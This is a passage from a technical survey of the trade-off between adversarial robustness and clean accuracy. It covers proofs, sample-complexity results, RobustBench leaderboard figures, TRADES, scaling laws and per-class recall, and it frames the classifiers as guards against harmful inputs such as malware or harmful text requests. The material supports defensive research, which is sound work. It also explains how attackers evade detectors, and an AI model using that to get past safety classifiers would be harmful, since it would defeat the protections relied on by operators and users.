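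The limit of δp/(1 − p) proved by Tsipras and colleagues holds for classifiers of any form, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers when they present their own theorem as its counterpart. The two results are compatible because their data assumptions and attack sizes differ. The strong feature in the earlier proof takes only two values, while Morris and colleagues require continuous densities that cross at a definite rate at the Bayes boundary. The earlier proof also sets the attack budget ε at twice the mean of the weak features, which is the gap between the two classes' means, while the newer bound is informative only when ε is small compared with such gaps.

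Their theorem is about distance rather than recall. A small shift of the boundary can change many answers if many inputs lie close to it, and the theorem does not fix the threshold or the false alarm rate. The constant can also be large, because with a smooth boundary it grows in proportion to the number of features, even if everything else about the densities stays the same. To extend the result to a finite training set, Morris and colleagues need on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For ten features (d = 10) and a budget of ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples.

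## Proofs and measurements that blame data and training

A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to find in practice, for example if learning it takes 10¹⁵ training examples. Several researchers think this is usually the case with photographs. People label the images in these collections, and they would give the same labels if every pixel were eight brightness steps lighter or darker, so human vision is both accurate and robust. If this view is right, the losses in the experiments come from too little data or poor training, and a better method could raise robust recall without lowering clean recall or adding false alarms.

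### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether images of different classes lie close enough together for an attacker to make a classifier confuse them. They measured the L∞ distance from every training image in four datasets to the nearest training image of another class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by ε |
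|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. Test images were slightly further from the training images of other classes. When the ratio is above 2, an attacker can't make two of these images from different classes identical, even by altering both. Many papers use a budget of 0.3 for the digits, and the ratio is still about 2.5.

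Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose every harmful input is at least 2r from every normal one, and let

s(x) = (distance from x to the nearest normal input) − (distance from x to the nearest harmful input)

A harmful input scores at least 2r and a normal input at most −2r. Changing an input by δ changes each of the two distances in the score by at most δ, so the score moves by at most 2δ. With the threshold at zero, no change smaller than r can alter the answer for either class. If attackers alter only harmful inputs, a guard can do better with a threshold of −2r. It still raises no false alarms and catches every clean harmful input, and an attacker must change a harmful input by at least 2r to evade it.

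The proof depends on the distances between all possible harmful and normal inputs, while the measurements cover only the images in the collections. These distances can differ greatly in high dimensions. Suppose a collection has 50,000 pictures of pure noise, each with 3,072 independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each picture is labelled by a coin toss. No classifier can label new pictures of this kind better than chance. Yet the probability that any two pictures with different labels lie within 0.9 of each other is only about 1 in 40,000, so the collection would almost certainly pass the separation test with a ratio of at least 29.

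Separation in a sample therefore can't show that a learnable robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. But the coin-toss pictures have no close pairs either, so human vision is stronger evidence that such a classifier exists for photographs.

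Neither kind of evidence carries over easily to malware or text. Yang and colleagues measured only images, and warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. In text, the two classes can be a single word apart, since replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in a question about a chemical can turn a normal request into a harmful one. A malware detector may receive only a list of the system functions that a program calls. A backup tool and ransomware both read, encrypt and rewrite files. If their lists are the same, the distance between them is zero, and a detector that uses only those lists can't tell them apart, however much training data it has.

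When a detector sees the whole file and attackers make only changes that keep a program harmful, the rule that defines harm is itself a perfect robust classifier. But knowing that such a rule exists isn't enough to learn or compute it.

### How many examples robust learning takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that a robust classifier can be much harder to learn than an accurate one. Its model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The ith of its d features has mean yθᵢ and standard deviation σ, and the learner doesn't know θ. The simplest way to learn is to multiply the features of one labelled example by its label and use the results as the weights of a weighted sum.

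Suppose d is 10,000, every θᵢ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A single example gives a very noisy estimate of each θᵢ, and the resulting weights have an average magnitude of about 4, most of it noise. On a clean input these errors largely cancel. The weighted sum, signed so that positive means the correct class, has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so one example is enough for more than 99.9% clean accuracy.

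An attacker prevents the errors from cancelling. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, a tenth of the noise in each feature, the attacker shifts every feature in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by 0.5‖w‖₁, or about 20,000, and accuracy drops to almost zero. If the learner averages four examples, the weights contain half as much noise, and accuracy under the attack is about 29%. With nine examples it is about 99%. Going from one example to nine improves clean accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

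One example is enough for clean accuracy if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). To withstand an attack, the learner must average enough examples to reduce the noise in each weight, σ/√n, to about 1/ε. That takes about ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√d when σ is at that limit. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method does much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every method's expected robust error is close to 50%.

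In their proof, the attacker has the same training examples as the learner. The attacker uses them to compute the best estimate of θ, then subtracts it from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. If the estimate is no larger than ε in any feature, this removes everything the learner could have known about the difference between the classes. The estimate grows with more examples, until it exceeds ε in some feature.

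The result depends heavily on the data. If every feature is either 1 or −1, a classifier can round each feature to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding step to their networks, they needed far fewer digits to make them robust. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

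In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a case where robust classification needs exponentially more training data than ordinary classification. Each input has d − 1 features that are 1 or −1, and the label can depend on them in any way. One more feature is tiny but always has the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can use that feature alone and always be right. An attacker can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the label for each combination of the other features separately. With 50,000 training examples, 23 features are enough to keep any learning method's average robust accuracy below 51%, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

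Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had shown earlier that, under reasonable assumptions, the number of examples needs to grow only polynomially. Both results can hold because Prach and Lampert allow every possible labelling rule, and real tasks are presumably more regular.

Prach and Lampert tested how closely CIFAR-10 resembles their construction by splitting its images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. When they removed the first 512 components, leaving about 2% of the variance, an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. A robust classifier can hardly use the remaining components, because a small change to an image overwrites them. The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network using only those fit the training images almost perfectly and reached only about 43% accuracy on test images.

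They also trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10, using a design that limits how fast the output can change and so provides certificates. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255 by about five points, while extra computation helped much less. At five points per doubling, a gain of 30 points takes 64 times as much data, and more once the gains from each doubling shrink.

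Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. With one setting of TRADES, the method that weights boundary error separately, dropout raised accuracy on house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. Both figures rose without new data, so the original network had not reached an unavoidable limit. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points and accuracy under attack by 2.4 points, which left clean accuracy about seven points below that of an ordinary network.

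### When correct examples raise clean error

A shortage of data explains why robust accuracy is low. Even with that shortage, a robust method could in principle match an ordinary one on clean inputs, but adversarial training usually doesn't. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how correctly labelled examples can make a model worse on clean inputs even when a perfect robust model is available.

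They used linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, so its weights are (1, 0, 1). The attacker may add or subtract (1, 1, −1), which leaves the true answer unchanged because the changes to the first and third features cancel. The true rule therefore has no error with or without the attack. The learner sees one training example, (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 1).

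Robust training adds the attacked version of the example, (1, 1, 0), also with the answer 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest choice splits them evenly, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1). These weights resist the attack completely, but they give the second feature a weight of 0.5 even though it has nothing to do with the answer. This mistake causes large errors if the second feature varies a lot. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 10.

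| Training data | Weights | Mean squared error, clean | Mean squared error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| The example and its attacked version | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| The same, plus unlabelled inputs | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The attacked example is correct and rules out only wrong models, yet clean error nearly triples. The learner favours small weights regardless of how much each feature varies. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that clean error can't rise in this way if all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, or if the training data determine every weight, as they do with enough varied examples.

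The last row of the table shows their repair, robust self-training. An ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. The robust model is then trained to fit the real examples, keep its answers the same under attack and otherwise stay as close as possible to the ordinary model's answers on the unlabelled inputs. Those inputs show that the second feature varies ten times as much as the first. Moving weight onto it would change many answers, so the learner gives it a weight of only 1/11. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the repaired model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its error under attack equals its clean error.

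The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled pictures and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Self-training raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network had 95.2% clean accuracy, so self-training recovered more than half of what adversarial training had lost. However, an ordinary network that also used the unlabelled pictures reached 96.4%, and by that fairer comparison the robust network was still 4.6 points less accurate. For attacks that rotate and shift the picture, adversarial training alone had not reduced clean accuracy, and self-training further raised accuracy both on clean pictures and under attack.

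The remaining 4.6 points could come from the data, the training or the task. Raghunathan and colleagues lean towards the data, because the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they used more labelled pictures. They also cite Yifei Min and colleagues, who found that more data can first widen and then close the gap if the attack is weak, but that the gap persists even with infinite data if the attack is strong enough to change the true class.

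Guard classifiers may gain less from the repair than image classifiers do. If one email in 10,000 is harmful, 500,000 unlabelled emails contain only about 50 harmful ones. Some of those may already be disguised, and the ordinary model would label them as normal. Prach and Lampert express the same reservation about such methods, writing that the model's labels should be fairly accurate as long as the unlabelled data are not adversarial.

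### Classifiers that are too simple

Even unlimited data won't help if the classifier can't represent a robust rule. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 100,000 features, a classifier that adds them up and takes the sign of the total is almost always right, because the total favours the correct label by 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 316. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can shift the total by 50,000, which flips its sign. If the classifier rounds each feature to 1 or −1 before adding, the attack has no effect.

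Without rounding, the voter has a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. A vote of one feature is right 51% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.5 can't reverse a feature of size 1. Adding features raises clean accuracy but makes the vote easier to attack. Nakkiran proved that no weighted sum of the features avoids this trade-off. The result is limited to classifiers of that kind, whereas in the proof with one strong feature and many weak ones, the trade-off holds for every classifier.

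Rounding is a small addition, but robustness can require far more. Nakkiran's second example combines a faint copy of the label with a set of bits from which the label is very hard to compute. Prach and Lampert later used a similar combination and concluded that a learner would need too many examples. In Nakkiran's version, a robust classifier would need exponential running time, even if its designer already knew the rule.

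The best evidence that this explanation doesn't apply to current image classifiers is that they can fit their training data robustly. Prach and Lampert trained a network that classified nearly every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with predictions certified not to change under L2 changes of size 1, but it did much worse on new images. They concluded that capacity "is not the current bottleneck", but expected larger networks to help once there is much more data. Fitting 50,000 images is easier than fitting the whole distribution, so the experiment doesn't rule out Nakkiran's explanation for larger training sets.

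*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) gives Nakkiran some support. Networks that favoured more complex functions withstood four gradient-based attacks better, but a preference for simpler functions could help against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's scores. The Pixle result matters because a complex function can have misleading gradients, which would make gradient-based attacks fail without making the classifier harder to fool.

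Training may sometimes go wrong even when the network is large enough. In an experiment with artificial data, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) combined features that separate the classes by a simple pattern with features that require a more complex one. Against small attacks, adversarial training produced robust networks that used only the simple features. Against larger attacks, perfect robustness required both kinds, and training collapsed to 50% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. More data of the same kind would not obviously fix this, since the simple features already classify clean inputs well.

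### Tolerating a small share of bad changes

Another response to the trade-off is to require less robustness. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an input as safe if the classifier answers correctly after at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the changes within the budget. With ρ = 0.01, up to 1% of random changes may fool it.

This small allowance removes most of the extra error in high dimensions. Suppose a classifier scores inputs with a weighted sum, and random changes have an L2 budget of 1. Only the part of a change that points along the weights affects the score. With 3,072 features, 99% of random changes move the input less than 0.042 in that direction, while an attacker can move it by the full 1. The classifier therefore needs less than a twentieth of the margin to withstand those random changes that it needs against an attacker. For two normally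 distributed classes, Robey and colleagues proved that the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features, for any positive ρ, but doesn't vanish as d grows when ρ is zero. They also constructed problems in which learning a probabilistically robust classifier takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while full robustness takes many more.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments used an L∞ budget of 8/255.

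| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

The new method loses less than a percentage point of clean accuracy and handles random changes best, but an attacker who searches for a bad change beats it almost every time. In the example with 3,072 features, only about one random change in 67 million would push an input that lies 0.1 from the decision boundary across it. An attacker who knows the weights can do so in a single step, a tenth of the size that the budget allows. Without the weights, an attacker can still try random changes, and if 1% of them work, finding one takes about 100 queries on average.

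When Robey and colleagues lowered ρ, accuracy under attack rose but clean accuracy fell, so the trade-off remained. Probabilistic robustness suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise in a car's camera, but it is a poor guide to a malware detector's robust recall. *PRBench* (2025) compares 13 training methods on clean accuracy, probabilistic robustness and adversarial robustness, so that readers can tell gains against random changes from gains against attackers.

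## Benchmark experiments on image classifiers

Most researchers who propose a defence for image classifiers run the same test on it, so networks from dozens of groups over several years can be compared. The results show how much accuracy on clean images has been lost in practice by making networks robust, and how much using more data and larger networks has reduced that loss.

### The standard test

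The tester lets an attacker change every pixel of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures by up to 8/255 to fool a trained network. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four programs that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. Two are refined versions of PGD, one searches for the nearest point where the network's answer changes, and one uses only the network's scores. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

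RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in the same year, lists clean and robust accuracy for 99 networks on CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (2020) explains that the organisers chose a fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. They only accept networks that AutoAttack can test fairly, which excludes those that make random choices or have zero gradients. They also accept results from stronger attacks and rank each network by its lowest known robust accuracy. For example, one network kept 71.3% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 64.2% against a stronger attack.

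The test has no threshold, so it gives no false alarm rate. It also uses a single budget, so it gives no distribution of attack sizes. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge was an exception, scoring each defence by the mean L2 size of the smallest change that defeated it. TRADES won out of about 2,000 submissions, with a mean 11.4% larger than the runner-up's.

### TRADES and the price of each further point

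In the form that later papers use, the TRADES method of Zhang and colleagues minimises the following loss, where β is the weight of the boundary term:

E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for picture x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second term penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. The second term doesn't involve the true class y, so it also works on unlabelled pictures, and Raghunathan and colleagues used it this way in one version of their self-training.

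When β is zero, this is ordinary training. When β is very large, the network does best by giving every picture the same answer, which no attack can change. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at ten settings in between, and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The last column below uses the break-even rule to show, for each increase in β, what share of inputs attackers must alter before the increase raises overall accuracy.

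| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 14% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 39% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 68% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The first increase in β raises robust accuracy by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than two, while the last raises robust accuracy by one point and lowers clean accuracy by two. On handwritten digits, at a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues think the loss is smaller because digits are easier to classify.

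The choice of attack affects these numbers too. A larger network with β at 6 kept 56.6% accuracy against PGD, but only 53.1% when later tested with AutoAttack. Against L-BFGS, a weaker attack, the same network looked less robust than a version with β at 1, with 81.6% accuracy to the other's 84.4%. When an attack rarely succeeds, accuracy under it mostly reflects clean accuracy, so the test favours the network with higher clean accuracy.

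### How the frontier moved

Changing β trades a network's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy. Over seven years, researchers also improved this trade-off. All the figures in this table are for CIFAR-10 at an attack size of 8/255, and the robust accuracy is the lowest that RobustBench lists for each network.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
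| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues, 2017) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Best entry of 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best entry of 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Best entry of 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The best network of 2024 is 6.5 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained network of 2017, and almost 30 points more accurate under attack. Much of the accuracy lost in the early experiments was therefore avoidable, as the theorists who blamed data and training had argued. The leading entries used larger networks and far more images, many of them synthetic.

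The remaining loss in clean accuracy is larger than the table suggests, because the ordinary network in the first row is much smaller than the 2024 winner, which also trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. The best ordinary classifiers reach nearly 100% on CIFAR-10, so the gap is closer to six points than to one.

The trade-off persists among entries that share the ordinary network's architecture. Across three of them, trained with 10 to 20 million synthetic pictures, robust accuracy falls from 67.7% to 67.3% to 63.9% as clean accuracy rises from 92.2% to 92.4% to 93.7%.

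The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the size of the changes a network is trained to resist. In late 2020, RobustBench ranked two networks with the same architecture from the same paper. The one trained for L∞ changes of 8/255 had 91.1% clean accuracy. The one trained for L2 changes of 0.5, which are much smaller, had 94.7%, practically the same as the ordinary network, and kept 80.5% under attack. Both used extra training data that the ordinary network lacked, so training for the smaller changes may still have reduced clean accuracy somewhat. The pattern fits the proofs in which resisting small changes reduces accuracy only slightly.

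On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best entry on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. In April 2026, the newest entries on the CIFAR-10 list were from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting networks.

### What more data and computation can buy

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether researchers could solve the CIFAR-10 problem just by training larger networks on more pictures. They used TRADES with β at 5 to train eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on collections of 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from generators of seven different qualities. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

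loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the pictures, and the formula also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit. E was 0.56 for pictures from one of the better generators and 0.48 for hypothetical pictures indistinguishable from real ones.

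According to the fit, the network and its training set should grow at about the same rate when the images are of good quality. The previous record holder had too many parameters for its data. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Increasing the training computation to more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations produced the record of 73.7%.

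Beyond that, robust accuracy is predicted to rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Approaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly a billion times the computation used to set the record, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The prediction assumes the same kind of network and training, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on improving both.

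To find out why accuracy should level off below 100%, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong. The three people classified about 64% of these pictures correctly. If they would also have correctly classified every picture that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

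Many of the pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

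This weakens the argument that human vision proves a perfect robust classifier exists at 8/255. The wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes don't save the argument, because an attacker can change what people see without turning one existing picture into another. Counting images changed in this way as evasions understates a guard's robust recall, as it did with the disarmed ransomware.

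The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people might have fooled them more often. The pictures also depend on which network is attacked. Guy Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks on robust networks fool people more than attacks on ordinary ones, so the human score could change when another network takes the record. The three participants also knew the purpose of the study. The ceiling is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude from a loss that mixes clean and attacked performance.

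### Methods that claim to improve both numbers

Some researchers try to reduce the trade-off without more data. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) started from an experiment on training pictures so close to the decision boundary that an attack of only 0.8/255 could push them across it. During adversarial training, they used much weaker attacks on these pictures, or none. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy rose when the weaker attacks were of a suitable size. Weakening the attacks on the other pictures destroyed much of the robustness.

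The method therefore limits attacks to a smaller size for pictures near the boundary and adds a penalty to the training loss. To compute the penalty, it makes two altered versions of a picture, for instance by cropping it differently, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions. The penalty pushes the network's answer to the blend towards the same mixture of its answers to the two unattacked versions. This is meant to let the network's internal response change gradually as a picture changes, as long as the final label stays the same.

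The results on CIFAR-10 depend on what the method competes with:

| Network and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18, best earlier method in the same test | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18, Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| PreActResNet-18, best earlier method of 2025 | 82.3% | 50.8% |
| PreActResNet-18, Robust Alignment with added techniques | 82.8% | 51.7% |

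The new method raises both clean and robust accuracy by about a point over plain adversarial training. On ResNet-18, it beats the best earlier method by 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as much as results vary between repeated runs. The gains are larger on PreActResNet-18, at 0.5 and 0.9 points, but an older method in the same comparison has 84.1% clean accuracy and 49.8% robust accuracy, so the new one doesn't beat every rival on both. On a larger network, Wang and colleagues report improvements of 0.06% and 0.42% over the best rival scores, but the two figures come from different versions of their method. The version with better robust accuracy has 4.7 points lower clean accuracy than the other.

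At most, then, the 2026 method slightly improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for small networks trained without extra data. Extra data has a much larger effect. According to RobustBench, a PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 87.4% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy in 2021, both well above the 2026 method's results on the same architecture.

Wang and colleagues also rank methods by the mean of clean and robust accuracy. This mean equals the overall accuracy when attackers have altered half of all inputs, which is a high share for most systems. On CIFAR-100, their method has the highest mean of ten methods, 42.1%, followed by an earlier method called MAIL with 41.6%. If attackers altered only a tenth of the inputs, MAIL would have the higher overall accuracy, 56.9% compared with 55.2%, because it is more accurate on clean pictures.

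*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a processing step to an existing hardened network. On the record network, the step raised robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but an attack that took the step into account brought robust accuracy down to 73.1%. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-100, where the original network had a robust accuracy of 42.7%. RobustBench lists the modified network at 44.8% against AutoAttack and 42.3% against the stronger attack.

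### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

Another approach is to run an ordinary network and a robust one side by side and average their class probabilities:

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_ordinary(x) + α · p_robust(x)

In the worst case, an attack makes the ordinary network completely certain of a wrong class. The mixture is still right if the robust network gives the correct class a lead of more than (1 − α)/α over that wrong class. With α at 0.6, the required lead is 0.67. If the robust network gives the correct class 0.85 and the wrong one 0.10, the mixture gives them 0.51 and 0.46 and is right. If the robust network gives them 0.60 and 0.30, the mixture is wrong, although the robust network alone would have been right.

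On clean pictures, the ordinary network helps where the robust one has low confidence. Suppose the robust network assigns 0.5 to a wrong class and 0.4 to the correct one, while the ordinary network assigns 0.95 to the correct class. The mixture then assigns 0.62 to the correct class. Mixing therefore works well if the robust network has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong on clean pictures.

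RobustBench lists two such mixtures from 2024. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* adds a third network that sets the mixing weight for each image. *MixedNUTS* applies a nonlinear function to the scores before mixing and needs no further training. Both use a large network trained with 50 million synthetic images as the robust part. The listed network that fits this description has 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% robust accuracy on its own.

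The first mixture and *MixedNUTS* both have 95.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracies of 68.1% and 69.7% respectively. Compared with that robust network, *MixedNUTS* gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 point of robust accuracy. By the break-even rule, this is worthwhile unless attackers alter more than about two thirds of the inputs. The mixtures extend the frontier, since no other entry on the list combines more than 95% clean accuracy with any robustness. The trade-off remains, however, because robust accuracy still falls and every picture has to pass through two networks.

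### Attacks that the training did not cover

Most of the networks on the leaderboard were trained against the same kind of attack that the test uses. To see how networks perform against other kinds of attack, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 hardened CIFAR-10 networks in *MultiRobustBench* against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included changes limited by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, shifts in colour, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortions, changes to the compressed image data, and changes limited by a learned measure of how different two pictures look.

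Some of the attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies against different attacks are not comparable. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a separate small network against each attack and expressed each defence's accuracy as a percentage of that network's accuracy. A defence with 30% accuracy against an attack scores 50 if the network trained against that attack has 60%.

The best average score over all 180 attacks was 67.8, for a network trained against three norms at once with additional data. A network trained only on L2 changes of up to 0.5 came second with 65.4. Its training covered fewer than 3% of the attacks in the test, so part of the robustness carries over to other attacks.

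The scores for the worst attack were far lower. Every network had at most 3.3% accuracy against at least one of the attacks, whereas random guessing would give 10%. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist, and the best defence against elastic distortions averaged a score of only 38 over the 20 attack strengths. The three networks with the best worst-case scores classified only about 72% of clean images correctly, so even this small protection came with a large loss of accuracy.

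The remedies that work on the standard test were less reliable here. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes against the learned measure of visual difference, and the two smaller ones generally did better on both clean accuracy and the average score. Adding a million synthetic pictures raised the average score but barely improved the worst-case score. Longer training also raised the average score, but it lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of the elastic distortions. An attacker who can choose the method will look for the worst case, so higher robust accuracy at 8/255 may not make an attack harder in practice.

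### Reading the benchmark as a test of a detector

CIFAR-10 has no harmful class, but any of its classes can be treated as harmful. If that class is dogs, the guard flags every picture that the network labels "dog". The test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, so 1,000 inputs are harmful and 9,000 are normal. Doing the same for every class gives ten guards, whose average recall equals the network's accuracy. Each misclassified picture is a missed input for one guard and a false alarm for another, so the average false alarm rate is the network's clean error divided by nine.

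| Network | Average clean recall | Average false alarm rate | Average robust recall at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.58% | 0% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.9% | 1.68% | 53.1% |
| *MixedNUTS* (2024) | 95.2% | 0.53% | 69.7% |
| Record network (2024) | 93.7% | 0.70% | 73.7% |

TRADES lowers recall by ten points and nearly triples the false alarms. Changing the threshold would have moved both in the same direction, so the average decline comes from a worse scoring function, at least at this operating point. Likewise, a defence with higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy improves all three average rates. The ten guards can still differ widely from one another, because robust training affects some classes more than others.

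An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of normal inputs, a seventh of the record network's rate, would have to raise the threshold. Clean and robust recall would both fall, by amounts that vary between networks and can't be calculated from the benchmark's two published accuracies. The ranking at 0.1% could therefore differ from the one on the leaderboard.

RobustBench also distributes many of the networks, so researchers could measure this directly by choosing a harmful class and comparing the networks at equal false alarm rates. The size of the test set would limit the precision. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only nine of the 9,000 normal pictures lie above the threshold, so chance would shift the measured rate by about a third. At 0.01%, the expected number is less than one.

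## Experiments on unequal classes, medical images and object detection

An operator who guards against one kind of harm needs to know the recall for that class, and adversarial training can lower it far more than it lowers average accuracy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured this drop for each class. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once with ordinary training and once on PGD attacks, and attacked both versions at 8/255. The table shows the two classes with the most errors under ordinary training and the two with the fewest. The last column applies the break-even rule to each class.

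| Class | Clean recall, ordinary training | Clean recall, adversarial training | Robust recall, adversarial training | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 58% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 33% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 5% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 6% |

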